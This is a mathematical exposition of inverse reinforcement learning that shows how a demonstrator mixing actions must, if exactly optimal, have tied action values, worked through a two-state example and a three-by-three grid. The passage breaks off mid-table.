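# Stochastic demonstrators in inverse reinforcement learning: when mixed actions force tied values

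## Demonstrators, rewards and occupancy measures

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring an agent's goals from a record of its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies a reward, which is a number for each action in each situation, and an algorithm searches for the behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. In the inverse problem, researchers observe the behaviour of an agent, called the demonstrator, and try to infer the reward. The demonstrator can be a person, an animal or a machine, and many papers call it the expert.

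Junca and Leiva (2025), in *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization*, use driving to show why one might want to infer a reward from demonstrations. A designer who writes the reward by hand has to decide how much weight to give speed, safety and cost, and may find it easier to deduce those weights by watching an expert driver. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, mention a psychologist trying to understand what motivates a mouse and a marketer watching visitors to a website.

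*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) traces inverse reinforcement learning to an "inverse problem of optimal control" that Kalman formulated in 1964. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, then posed the problem for the decision processes that reinforcement learning uses, and they assumed that the demonstrator behaves optimally. Under that assumption, if a demonstrator sometimes takes one action and sometimes another in the same situation, both actions must have exactly the same value to it. Whether that equality is believable is a harder question, and even stating it properly requires some formal definitions.

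### Decision processes, policies and values

A finite Markov decision process has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and a rule P(s′ | s, a) for the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The process is called Markov because this probability does not depend on earlier states or actions. A start distribution μ gives the probability of beginning in each state. A reward function r(s, a) assigns a number to each state-action pair. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards, so a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t.

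A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A deterministic policy picks one action in each state. A stochastic policy π assigns a probability π(a | s) to each action a in state s, and the agent samples from these probabilities each time it visits the state.

Most of the argument uses one small example with two states, X and Y, and two actions, stay and move. Both actions are deterministic. Staying keeps the agent in its current state, and moving takes it to the other. The discount factor is 0.5, and the agent starts in X or Y with equal probability. At X the demonstrator stays with probability 0.9 and moves with probability 0.1. At Y it always moves. The demonstrator's reward is unknown.

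For any candidate reward, the value V^π(s) is the total discounted reward that an agent can expect if it starts in s and follows π. The action value Q^π(s, a) is the same quantity for an agent that takes action a first and follows π afterwards. The best achievable value, V∗(s), satisfies the Bellman equation

V∗(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V∗(s′) },

where the sum runs over next states s′. The expression in braces is Q∗(s, a), the value of taking a now and acting optimally from then on. The gap of an action is V∗(s) − Q∗(s, a), the price of taking that action once. An optimal action has a gap of zero and every other action has a positive one.

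Suppose every step at X gives a reward of 1, whatever the agent does, and every step at Y gives 0. Staying at X forever is then worth 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2, so V∗(X) = 2. The best plan from Y is to move at once, which gives 0 now and half of V∗(X) afterwards, so V∗(Y) = 1. Moving from X gives 1 plus half of V∗(Y), or 1.5, so moving at X has a gap of 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. Staying at Y also has a gap of 0.5.

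For any reward, at least one deterministic policy is optimal when the agent sees the full state. Müller and Montúfar (2021) recall this standard fact in *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs*, although their paper studies agents that see only part of the state. So whatever the reward, the demonstrator could have done as well by always choosing one action at X instead of mixing.

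### The inverse problem and the constant reward

In Ng and Russell's version of the problem, the learner knows everything about the decision process except the reward. It also has either the demonstrator's policy or a finite set of trajectories, which are recorded sequences of states and actions. The task is to find a reward under which the demonstrator's policy is optimal. Ng and Russell first characterised all such rewards.

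Amin and Singh restate that characterisation for a deterministic policy and a reward R that depends on the state alone. Write P_π for the matrix of transition probabilities under the policy and P_a for the matrix that results when the agent takes action a everywhere. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

in every component. The factor (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is just the list of values V^π. The condition therefore compares where the policy leads next with where a one-step deviation to a would lead, and requires the policy's destination to be worth at least as much on average. Since a deterministic policy uses a single action in each state, ties between actions that the demonstrator uses never come up in this form of the theorem. They come up once the policy is stochastic.

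The condition is a set of linear inequalities that a great many rewards satisfy. Ng and Russell called this degeneracy and treated it as a key issue for all their algorithms. The extreme case is a constant reward. If every state-action pair has the same reward c, every policy has value c/(1 − γ) from every state, so every policy is optimal and the constant reward explains any behaviour. Amin and Singh point out that this has been known since the problem was first formulated, and that more data do not help, because the constant reward remains consistent with any number of further experiments, including experiments in new environments. They add that an algorithm that always recognised an indifferent agent would have to get other agents wrong, because an indifferent agent may behave exactly like one with preferences.

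Amin and Singh regard this kind of ambiguity as superficial, because multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding the same constant everywhere changes only its units and baseline. A more interesting ambiguity arises when two rewards both fit the behaviour seen in one environment but would produce different behaviour in another. Observing the agent in well-chosen further environments can resolve this second kind. Ng and Russell, who worked with one environment, suggested heuristics that pick a reward under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by as much as possible.

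### Occupancy measures

Values depend on the policy in a complicated way, because a change of action in one state alters how often the agent reaches the others. The problem becomes linear if one describes behaviour by where the agent spends its time. The occupancy measure of a policy is

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ γ^t Pr(the agent is in s and takes a at step t),

with the sum over t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The factor 1 − γ makes the entries add up to one. One can picture it as follows: after each step the process ends with probability 1 − γ, and d(s, a) is the chance that (s, a) was the last thing to happen. In the example that amounts to tossing a fair coin after every step.

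The demonstrator's occupancy measure takes two lines of algebra. Let x and y be its discounted shares of time at X and Y. Half of all discounted time falls on the first step, and the start is uniform, so each state receives 1/4 from the start. The rest arrives from earlier steps, discounted by one half:

x = 1/4 + 1/2 (0.9x + y)

y = 1/4 + 1/2 (0.1x)

The solution is x = 10/14 and y = 4/14. Splitting x in the ratio nine to one gives the whole vector, in the order (X stay, X move, Y stay, Y move):

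d = (9/14, 1/14, 0, 4/14).

Dividing each entry of the occupancy measure by the total for its state returns the policy, π(a | s) = d(s, a) / Σ d(s, a′). At X this gives (9/14)/(10/14) = 0.9, the original probability. Junca and Leiva cite Puterman for the general result that every policy of this kind has an occupancy measure, and that conditioning any occupancy measure on the state gives a policy that produces it. The division works only for states that the agent visits. If every state has a positive chance of being the starting state, as in the example, it works for all of them. Otherwise, an occupancy measure doesn't determine what the agent would do in states it never reaches.

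Not every list of numbers is an occupancy measure. The time spent in a state must equal the time that flows into it, and so for each state s

Σ d(s, a) = (1 − γ)μ(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) d(s′, a′),

where the left-hand sum runs over actions and the right-hand sum over all pairs (s′, a′). These are the flow equations. Müller and Montúfar give an explicit version of the classical theorem that, together with d ≥ 0, they describe the occupancy measures completely. The set of solutions is a polytope, a flat-sided body with finitely many corners, and the corners come from the deterministic policies.

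For the example the flow equations are

d(X, stay) + d(X, move) = 1/4 + 1/2 [d(X, stay) + d(Y, move)]

d(Y, stay) + d(Y, move) = 1/4 + 1/2 [d(X, move) + d(Y, stay)].

Two equations in four unknowns leave two dimensions. The occupancy polytope is a quadrilateral with one corner for each of the four deterministic policies.

| At X | At Y | Occupancy measure (X stay, X move, Y stay, Y move) |
|---|---|---|
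| stay | move | (3/4, 0, 0, 1/4) |
| move | move | (0, 1/2, 0, 1/2) |
| stay | stay | (1/2, 0, 1/2, 0) |
| move | stay | (0, 1/4, 3/4, 0) |

The demonstrator's policy is a mixture of the policies in the top two rows, which differ only at X, and its occupancy measure is a mixture of theirs. The policy weights are 0.9 and 0.1, but the occupancy weights are 6/7 and 1/7. The demonstrator spends 10/14 of its time at X, while an agent that always leaves X spends half its time there, so the demonstrator has more chances to leave. Müller and Montúfar derive the general correction for two policies that differ in one state, which here gives a weight of 0.1 × (10/14)/(1/2) = 1/7.

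### The linear program and its dual

The point of all this is that reward is linear in occupancy. The return of a policy, its expected discounted reward from the start distribution scaled by 1 − γ, is the sum of r(s, a)d(s, a) over all pairs, or r·d for short. Finding an optimal policy is then a linear program:

maximise r·d, subject to the flow equations and d ≥ 0.

Every linear program has a partner, its dual, with the same optimal value. Here the dual has one variable v(s) for each state:

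minimise (1 − γ) Σ μ(s)v(s), subject to v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a)v(s′) for every s and a.

The constraints make v(s) an upper bound on what any agent can earn from s, and minimising presses that bound down until, in every state that can be a starting state, it meets the optimal value V∗(s). (Papers disagree about which of the two programs to call the primal; nothing depends on it.)

With a reward of 1 for each step at X, the four corners in the table have returns of 3/4, 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4. The best policy is to stay at X and move at Y. In the dual, v = (2, 1) also gives 1/2 × (1/2 × 2 + 1/2 × 1) = 3/4. The demonstrator's return is 10/14, which is 1/28 less than 3/4.

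### The feasible reward set

The feasible reward set contains every reward under which the demonstrator's policy is exactly optimal. If d_E is the demonstrator's occupancy measure, then r belongs to the set when r·d_E ≥ r·d for every d in the polytope. Because r·d is linear in d, it is enough to check the corners. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, also state the test through the dual: r is in the set exactly when some v satisfies all the dual constraints and has (1 − γ) Σ μ(s)v(s) = r·d_E. Such a v is a certificate that no policy could earn more than the demonstrator's.

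This is an instance of inverse optimisation, the problem of finding which objectives would make a given decision optimal. Chan, Mahmood and Zhu (2021) review the field in *Inverse Optimization* and remark that it developed in parallel with inverse reinforcement learning, with little exchange between the two.

Definitions of the feasible set vary a little. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) keeps every reward between −1 and 1, while the 2026 paper uses non-negative rewards that sum to one. Both constraints fix the scale, but both allow a constant reward. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) describes the feasible set as all the objectives the expert may be optimising, and notes that several earlier papers used a more restrictive definition, which requires the expert's policy in every state. The two definitions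 agree in the example because the demonstrator visits both states. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) works with advantages, which for an optimal policy are the gaps with their sign reversed. It credits Ng and Russell with the implicit description of the set and Metelli and colleagues (2021) with an explicit one.

The demonstrator at X stays nine times in ten, and from Y it always heads straight back. Most people who watched this would guess that it likes being at X. But the reward that gives 1 for each step at X is not in the feasible set, because the demonstrator loses 1/28 under it relative to an optimal policy. If only the reward for moving away from X can change, it has to rise from 1 to exactly 1.5, which makes moving worth 2, the same as staying. The alternative is to keep the simple guess and give up exact optimality. The one move in ten could then be an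 occasional slip rather than evidence that moving is as good as staying, as in the softmax model, where better actions are more probable but worse ones still occur.

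## Deriving the ties that a mixed policy forces

The reward of 1.5 for moving away from X is one case of a general result. If a demonstrator is exactly optimal, all the actions it uses in a state it visits must have the same long-run value. This equality is a forced tie. To find the forced ties, one lists the actions the demonstrator uses, identifies the face of the occupancy polytope that its occupancy measure lies on, and writes one equation for each independent direction in that face.

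### From the support to the minimal face

The support of a policy in a state is the set of actions it takes there with positive probability. In a state that the demonstrator visits, these are also the actions with positive occupancy, because d(s, a) is the share of time spent in s multiplied by π(a | s). In the example, the support is stay and move at X, and only move at Y. The occupancy measure (9/14, 1/14, 0, 4/14) therefore has its only zero at (Y, stay).

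A face of a polytope is a flat part of its boundary, such as a corner or an edge, or the whole polytope. All occupancy measures satisfy the flow equations, so the boundary comes only from the conditions d(s, a) ≥ 0, and each face is the set of occupancy measures for which certain entries are zero. A face that contains the demonstrator can fix an entry at zero only if that entry is zero for the demonstrator. The smallest such face, called the demonstrator's minimal face, fixes all of the demonstrator's zeros. In the example, the demonstrator's only zero is d(Y, stay), so its minimal face is the edge between the corners (3/4, 0, 0, 1/4) and (0, 1/2, 0, 1/2).

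One can also identify the face from the policy. The set of all policies is itself a polytope, which in the example is a square with the probabilities of staying at X and at Y as its axes. Müller and Montúfar prove that the map from policies to occupancy measures sends faces to faces. The policies that never use certain state-action pairs map to the occupancy measures with zeros at those pairs. If every policy visits every state, the match is one to one and preserves dimension, so the four edges of the square become the four edges of the quadrilateral.

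The map distorts distances along an edge. The demonstrator is a tenth of the way along its edge of the square but a seventh of the way along its edge of the quadrilateral. Müller and Montúfar also show that this correction doesn't depend on the start distribution, so an agent that always began at Y would have the same weights. If someone used the weights as probabilities to pick one of the two deterministic policies at the outset, 6/7 for "stay at X" and 1/7 for "leave X", and then followed it forever, they would on average spend their time exactly as the demonstrator does.

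The same geometry applies in higher dimensions when there are more states. Dressler, Garrote-López and colleagues (2022), in *Algebraic Optimization of Sequential Decision Problems*, give an example with three states and two actions whose occupancy polytope is a distorted cube, with the same corners, edges and faces as an ordinary one. A demonstrator that mixes actions in only one state lies on an edge, one that mixes in two lies on a two-dimensional face, and one that mixes in all three lies in the interior, so its minimal face is the whole polytope.

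In general, each visited state with k supported actions adds k − 1 to the dimension of the minimal face. This is because only the entries in the support can vary on that face, and each visited state imposes one flow equation on them. The example has three such entries and two equations, which leaves one dimension. The dimension also equals the number of independent ties, since it takes k − 1 equations to make the values of k actions equal.

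### Two proofs

The first proof expresses the demonstrator's loss in terms of gaps. Fix any reward r and let V∗ be its optimal values. Multiply the flow equation of each state s by V∗(s), add the results over all states, and collect the terms that belong to each state-action pair. This gives

(1 − γ) Σ μ(s)V∗(s) = Σ d(s, a) { V∗(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a)V∗(s′) }.

The left-hand side is the best return that any policy can achieve. Now subtract the demonstrator's own return, Σ r(s, a)d(s, a), from both sides. What remains on the left is the demonstrator's loss, and on the right

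loss = Σ d(s, a) { V∗(s) − r(s, a) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a)V∗(s′) } = Σ d(s, a) × gap(s, a).

The loss is an average of the gaps, weighted by how much time the demonstrator spends on each action. Occupancies and gaps are never negative, so the terms can't cancel. If the loss is zero, every term is zero, and any action with positive occupancy must have a gap of zero. All supported actions in a visited state are then tied at the value V∗(s). Conversely, if every supported action in the visited states has a gap of zero, the loss is zero.

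With a reward of 1 for each step at X, the formula reproduces the loss of 1/28. The only supported action with a positive gap is moving at X. Its gap is 0.5 and it takes up 1/14 of discounted time, so the loss is 0.5 × 1/14 = 1/28.

In linear programming, this argument is called complementary slackness. A variable can be positive at an optimum only if the matching dual constraint holds with equality. Junca and Leiva state it for finite decision processes, using costs instead of rewards, and use it to describe all the costs under which the demonstrator is optimal. Kamoutsi, Schmitt-Förster and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces*, prove a version for continuous states and actions, such as positions and steering angles. In that version, the sum becomes an integral, and the gap must be zero except on a set of state-action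 pairs where the demonstrator spends zero total time.

The theorem also covers demonstrators whose choices depend on the past, so an exactly optimal demonstrator that uses both actions in the same state produces a tie even if it never randomises. Suppose it stays at X on nine visits, leaves on the tenth, and repeats the cycle. Both actions at X then have positive occupancy. Because the reward and the transitions depend only on the current state and action, exact optimality forces the same tie as before.

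The second proof uses occupancy measures instead of values. The demonstrator's occupancy measure is 6/7 that of always staying at X plus 1/7 that of always leaving it. Return is linear in occupancy, so the demonstrator's return is the same weighted average of the two policies' returns. Neither return can exceed the maximum. If either fell below it, the average would too, and the demonstrator would not be optimal. Both policies must be optimal and therefore have equal returns.

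The same reasoning covers the whole minimal face, however many corners it has. For any point d on that face, we can extend the line from d to the demonstrator slightly past the demonstrator and stay inside the polytope. The entries that are zero on the face remain zero, and the others are strictly positive at the demonstrator, so a small enough step keeps them positive. The demonstrator is therefore a mixture of d and the endpoint of the extended line, so d must also be optimal.

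The first proof compares actions within a state, and the second compares whole policies. Both assume that the demonstrator maximises a quantity that is linear in its occupancy measure, so neither applies to a demonstrator that likes variety for its own sake.

### The tie in the example

To write the tie out, start with the values. A demonstrator that stays at X forever collects r(X, stay) at every step, so V(X) = 2·r(X, stay). From Y it moves to X at once, which gives V(Y) = r(Y, move) + r(X, stay). Moving at X is worth r(X, move) plus half of V(Y), and this has to equal V(X). Rearranged, the condition is

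r(X, move) = 1.5·r(X, stay) − 0.5·r(Y, move).

The demonstrator never stays at Y, so there is no equation for that action, only the requirement that it should not be better than moving. Staying once at Y and then acting optimally is worth r(Y, stay) plus half of V(Y). For this to be at most V(Y),

r(Y, stay) ≤ 0.5·(r(Y, move) + r(X, stay)).

Together, the equation and the inequality describe the feasible reward set of the example completely.

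The equation is easier to understand as a comparison of two ways to spend two steps. An agent at X can stay twice, which earns r(X, stay) and then half as much again, or it can make the round trip to Y and back, which earns r(X, move) and then half of r(Y, move). Either way it is back at X after two steps with the same future ahead of it. The two must pay the same:

1.5·r(X, stay) = r(X, move) + 0.5·r(Y, move).

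If the reward is 1 for staying at X and 0 for moving back from Y, the reward for leaving X must be 1.5, as found earlier. Staying and leaving then have the same long-run value, although their immediate rewards differ by 0.5. This difference offsets the loss from arriving at Y, which is worth 1, instead of remaining at X, which is worth 2, after the discount of one half. A demonstrator that mixes two actions therefore doesn't necessarily get the same immediate reward from both.

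The coefficients come from the discount factor. For a general γ, the round trip has to satisfy (1 + γ)·r(X, stay) = r(X, move) + γ·r(Y, move), so at γ = 0.9 the reward for leaving X would have to be 1.9 instead of 1.5. A learner who assumes the wrong discount factor will derive the wrong tie. The start distribution doesn't appear in the equation and matters only because it determines which states the demonstrator visits.

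The geometry gives the same equation in one line. Subtract one end of the demonstrator's edge from the other and scale up, and the direction of the edge is (3, −2, 0, −1). If a reward makes every point on the edge equally good, it must be perpendicular to this direction, and so

3·r(X, stay) − 2·r(X, move) − r(Y, move) = 0,

which is the tie again. For a larger problem this is a practical recipe. Pick one supported action in every visited state, then change the choice in one state at a time, and set the return of each changed policy equal to the return of the original.

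A tie becomes much more restrictive when the reward has to take a particular form. Many applications use a reward that depends only on the state. In the example, both actions at X would then give reward x, and both actions at Y would give reward y. The tie becomes x = 1.5x − 0.5y, which holds only if x = y. So every state-only reward consistent with this demonstrator is constant.

Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, find a similar result for decision processes whose rewards and transitions are both linear in a fixed list of features. The actions the demonstrator uses must have the largest optimal value, and action values in this setting are also linear in the features. If no hyperplane separates the features of the used actions from those of the unused ones at any time step, then the only consistent reward is zero everywhere.

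### All the consistent rewards at once

The conditions so far test a candidate reward. One can also turn them around and generate every consistent reward directly. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the formula for problems with a fixed number of steps. In the discounted notation used here it becomes

r(s, a) = v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a)v(s′) − A(s, a)·1{π(a | s) = 0}.

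The last factor equals 1 if the demonstrator never takes action a in state s, and 0 if it sometimes does. The value v(s) can be any number for each state, and the penalty A(s, a) can be any non-negative number for each unused action. These choices produce exactly the set of consistent rewards.

The first two terms form a shaping reward, which is the value of the current state minus the discounted expected value of the next state. Over a whole trajectory, these terms cancel except for the value of the starting state, so a shaping reward makes every policy equally good. Only the penalties in a consistent reward can therefore make one policy better than another, and they apply only to actions that the demonstrator never uses. The reward for each supported action is just the shaping part, so the supported actions in a state tie in value.

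In the example there are two values and one penalty to choose:

r(X, stay) = 0.5·v(X)

r(X, move) = v(X) − 0.5·v(Y)

r(Y, move) = v(Y) − 0.5·v(X)

r(Y, stay) = 0.5·v(Y) − A.

With v(X) = 2 and v(Y) = 1, the first three rewards are 1, 1.5 and 0, as before. Three free numbers determine the four rewards, so the rewards must satisfy one equation, which is the tie.

If a demonstrator uses every action in every state, the formula contains no penalties. The only rewards consistent with its behaviour are then the shaping rewards, so exact optimality implies that the demonstrator is indifferent between all policies. This holds even for a demonstrator that picks the apparently best action 99% of the time and spreads the remaining 1% over all the others.

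### Probabilities drop out

The tie does not depend on the specific probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. A demonstrator that chose between the two actions at X with equal probability would lie elsewhere on the same edge, with occupancy weights of 2/5 and 3/5, and would have the same consistent rewards. The condition changes only at the two ends of the edge.

| Probability of moving at X | Occupancy weight of "leave X" | Condition on r(X, move) |
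|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | at most 1.5·r(X, stay) − 0.5·r(Y, move) |
| 0.001 | about 0.0015 | equal to it |
| 0.1 | 1/7 | equal to it |
| 0.5 | 3/5 | equal to it |
| 1 | 1 | at least that much |

Metelli and colleagues run into this when they ask how much the feasible set can change if the learner has slightly wrong estimates of the transitions and of the demonstrator's policy. An error in the transition probabilities enters their bound in proportion to its size. An error in the policy enters only if it changes whether some action has probability zero, and then it enters at full strength. In the terms of the table, the difference between 0.1 and 0.5 has no effect at all, while the difference between 0 and 0.001 turns an inequality into an equation. (This puts a heavy burden on deciding from finite data whether a rare action really belongs to the demonstrator's policy.)

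If the demonstrator is exactly optimal, the nine-to-one ratio at X carries no information about the reward, although most observers would take it as the most informative thing about the behaviour there. An exactly optimal agent has no reason to prefer one way of mixing tied actions over another. Learning anything from the frequencies requires a different model of how the demonstrator chooses.

### States that the demonstrator never visits

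The loss formula gives every gap in an unvisited state a weight of zero, so what the demonstrator would do there forces no tie. If we change the example so that the agent always starts at X and the demonstrator always stays there, the demonstrator never visits Y. Even if it would toss a coin between staying and moving at Y, its occupancy measure is (1, 0, 0, 0), and the two actions at Y can have different values. The one-to-one match between the faces of the two polytopes also fails here, because all policies that stay at X share this occupancy measure, whatever they do at Y.

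The rewards at Y are still constrained, because the value of an unvisited state must be low enough to explain why the demonstrator doesn't go there. If staying at X gives a reward of 1 and leaving gives 0, moving to Y must not be worth more than staying, which requires V∗(Y) ≤ 4. So r(Y, stay) can be at most 2 and r(Y, move) at most 3.

The formula of Metelli and colleagues gives a different answer here because it uses the stricter definition of the feasible set, which requires optimality in every state. The imagined coin toss at Y would therefore count as a tie. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, argue against this requirement. It doesn't help someone who wants to train an agent with the recovered reward, since an optimal agent won't visit the states that the demonstrator never reached. A learner with only a fixed set of recordings also can't check it, because the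 recordings contain no behaviour from those states. Lazzati and colleagues prove that, for deterministic demonstrators, an agent loses no return exactly when it acts optimally in the visited states, whatever it would do elsewhere.

The loss formula shows that the same point holds for stochastic demonstrators. To adapt the explicit formula, we replace the condition π(a | s) = 0 with d(s, a) = 0, so that every action in an unvisited state can receive a penalty.

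### No margin between supported actions

Heuristics like Ng and Russell's, which maximize the margin over the alternatives, cannot separate supported actions. At X, the gap between staying and moving is zero under every consistent reward, whatever the choice of v or A. If a learner treats staying as the demonstrator's real choice at X and requires it to beat moving by even 0.01, no exactly consistent reward meets that requirement.

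A margin can still apply to unused actions. In the example, a larger penalty A makes staying at Y worse, and a margin method would widen only that gap. Metelli and colleagues define a margin condition that requires each action's gap to be either zero or at least a fixed amount β. This rules out positive gaps smaller than β but allows any number of actions to tie, including actions that the demonstrator never takes.

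Whole policies also tie in their returns. If the demonstrator is optimal, every policy on the minimal face containing it has the same return as the demonstrator, so a mixed demonstrator cannot be the only optimal policy under any reward.

### What re-optimisation returns

Suppose a learner has found a consistent reward and trains a new agent on it. In the example, the policies that could result depend on A, the penalty for staying at Y. If A is positive, the optimal policies are those that move at Y, whatever they do at X, and their occupancy measures make up the demonstrator's edge. If A is zero, the reward is a pure shaping reward and every policy is optimal.

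In their 2026 paper, Kim and colleagues prove the general result that, for any consistent reward, the optimal occupancy measures form a face containing the demonstrator. They also prove that if the reward lies in the relative interior of the feasible set, and so not on its edge, this face is the minimal one.

No policy outside the minimal face can tie with the demonstrator under such a reward r. Suppose one did. Under some other consistent reward, r̄, that policy is strictly worse than the demonstrator. Since r is in the interior, we can move it a small distance directly away from r̄ and still have a consistent reward. But this move makes the outside policy strictly better than the demonstrator, which contradicts consistency.

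The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Kim and colleagues rule out negative rewards, so a reward with a zero entry also lies on the boundary of their set. One example is the reward that gives 1 for staying at X, 1.5 for moving from X, and 0 for either action at Y. Scaled to sum to one, it lies on the boundary because of its two zeros, but staying at Y has a gap of 0.5 and the optimal set is exactly the demonstrator's edge.

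Even in this favourable case, the new agent need not behave like the demonstrator. Under the reward just described, the demonstrator and every other policy on its edge earn a return of 3/4. A standard planning algorithm breaks the tie at X arbitrarily and usually returns a deterministic policy. The new agent could therefore never leave X once it is there, or leave at every opportunity and spend only half its time at X, although the demonstrator stayed nine times in ten.

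## Judging whether an exact tie is plausible

If a demonstrator that mixes actions is exactly optimal, those actions must have equal values. Anyone with no reason to expect such ties in the task therefore has to doubt that the demonstrator is exactly optimal. A first step is to check how many reward functions make the mixed policy exactly optimal.

### What each extra action costs

A reward is a list of |S||A| numbers, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions, so it is a point in a space of |S||A| dimensions. Each independent direction in the demonstrator's minimal face imposes one tie on an exactly consistent reward and so removes one dimension. The remaining conditions are inequalities, which make the set smaller without flattening it. Therefore

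dimension of the feasible reward set = |S||A| − dimension of the minimal face.

Kim and colleagues describe the same set geometrically. Apart from their normalisation, it is the normal cone at the demonstrator's occupancy measure, which contains every direction in which no point of the polytope lies further out than that measure. At a corner, such a direction can tilt slightly any way and stay in the cone, but on an edge it must stay perpendicular to the edge.

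| Demonstrator in the example | Minimal face | Dimension of the feasible set |
|---|---|---|
| Always stays at X, always moves at Y | a corner (0) | 4 |
| Mixes at X, always moves at Y | an edge (1) | 3 |
| Mixes at both X and Y | the whole quadrilateral (2) | 2 |

When the demonstrator visits every state, the explicit formula for consistent rewards gives the same count. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, use the formula to show that a deterministic demonstrator's feasible set has the full |S||A| dimensions. Each extra action the demonstrator takes with positive probability at a visited state removes a penalty that could otherwise be chosen freely, which lowers the dimension by one.

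The whole polytope has dimension |S|(|A| − 1) if the agent can reach every state, as Müller and Montúfar prove and *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also notes. A demonstrator that mixes all actions everywhere therefore leaves only the |S| dimensions of shaping rewards. (Inverse optimisation has the same trouble with any observed decision in the interior of its feasible region.)

The equations required for exact ties add up quickly in larger problems. Lazzati and Metelli run simulations on a ten-by-ten grid with five actions, which has 500 reward entries. A demonstrator that used two actions in each of the 100 cells would impose 100 separate equations on those entries.

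### Why the tie looks like an artefact

A deterministic demonstrator's feasible set fills some fraction of the space of rewards, but an exact tie restricts the reward to a three-dimensional slice of the four-dimensional space, which has zero volume. If the demonstrator's reward is drawn from a distribution with a density, the probability that it lies exactly on the slice is therefore zero.

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) contains a short general proof that, when rewards are drawn from a continuous distribution, a single corner of the polytope is optimal with probability one. Two different occupancy measures d and d′ earn the same return only if (d − d′)·r = 0. The rewards that satisfy this equation form a hyperplane, which has no volume and therefore has probability zero. A finite polytope has finitely many pairs of corners (six in the example), so the hyperplanes for all these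 pairs together also have probability zero.

*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion when the environment varies. The difference in performance between two policies is an analytic function of the environment, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero.

So a demonstrator that really mixes actions is almost surely not an exact optimiser of a reward drawn from a continuous distribution. It also could not have got stuck at a mixture while climbing towards higher reward. Müller and Montúfar show that, for a generic reward and an agent that sees the full state, only deterministic policies can be critical points, where small changes of policy bring no first-order gain.

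Bayesian methods also commonly assume continuous distributions. The usual prior makes every reward entry uniform between −1 and 1. Lazzati and Metelli show that this prior doesn't treat all policies equally. In one small environment with four deterministic policies, one of them is optimal for only a sixth of the rewards as the discount factor approaches 1, rather than the quarter a neutral prior would give it. They propose a prior that does treat all deterministic policies equally, but rewards with more than one optimal policy have zero volume, so they still have probability zero under this prior, as they would under any density.

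A small change in reward can also break a tie. *From Optimal Actions to World Models* (2026) proves that if a deterministic policy is optimal under some reward, an arbitrarily small bonus for following it makes it the only optimal one. In the example, staying and leaving tie under the reward that gives 1 for staying at X, 1.5 for leaving it and 0 for either action at Y. Adding 0.01 to the reward for either action at X makes that action strictly better. By contrast, *Towards Blackwell Optimality* (2025), which studies long-run average reward, shows that a unique optimal policy remains the unique optimum under any small enough change to the problem.

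### Tasks with built-in ties

The argument that exact ties have probability zero is valid, but it assumes that rewards are drawn from a continuous distribution, which is false for many tasks. Designers write rewards in round numbers, such as one point for winning a game and none for losing. A continuous distribution gives these rewards probability zero, even though people use them.

The clearest exception is a pair of interchangeable actions, such as two buttons that call the same lift. If the reward depends only on the state, two actions with identical transitions have equal value under every reward. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) makes this exception explicit by treating such actions as equivalent in its proof that optimal behaviour is almost always unique. This kind of tie does not reduce the dimension of the set of possible rewards, because every state-only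 reward already satisfies it.

Symmetry produces ties too. If an environment and its reward are mirror-symmetric, an action and its reflection have the same value in any state on the line of symmetry. Equal step costs tie all routes of the same length. So does a sparse reward, given only on reaching the goal, when the agent discounts the future. Without discounting or a deadline, a sparse reward ties all routes that eventually reach the goal, whatever their length. Kim and colleagues list sparse rewards with the constant reward as degenerate solutions that a learner would want to avoid, because they may fail to separate good behaviour from bad. That worry is sensible when choosing a reward to train on, but it doesn't make the demonstrator's own reward any less likely to be sparse.

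Restricting the form of the reward can make even a deterministic demonstrator look impossible. Lazzati and Metelli consider a two-state environment with the same transitions as the example and a reward that depends only on the state. An agent that always moves, from X to Y and back, is optimal only if the two states have exactly equal rewards. Under a continuous prior over state rewards, that equality has probability zero, even though the agent never mixes actions. Anyone who rejects mixed demonstrators because they have probability zero should also reject this one or reconsider the prior.

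### A three-by-three grid

Suppose an agent starts in the top-left cell of a three-by-three grid and has to reach the bottom-right cell. It can move up, down, left or right, each step gives a reward of −1, and the task ends on arrival. Rewards are not discounted, although the ties below would hold at any discount factor.

A shortest path takes two steps right and two steps down in some order, so there are six shortest paths, all of cost 4. In the bottom row the agent has to go right, and in the last column it has to go down. The other four cells form a two-by-two block at the top left. In each of them, going right and going down both lead one step closer to the goal, so the two actions tie exactly. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between them is exactly optimal.

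Now let the cost of a step depend slightly on the cell that the agent enters:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | start | 1.02 | 0.99 |
| Row 2 | 1.01 | 0.98 | 1.03 |
| Row 3 | 0.97 | 1.01 | 1.00 (goal) |

No cost has changed by more than 3%. Working backwards from the goal gives the cheapest total cost after each choice:

| Cell | Go right | Go down | Gap |
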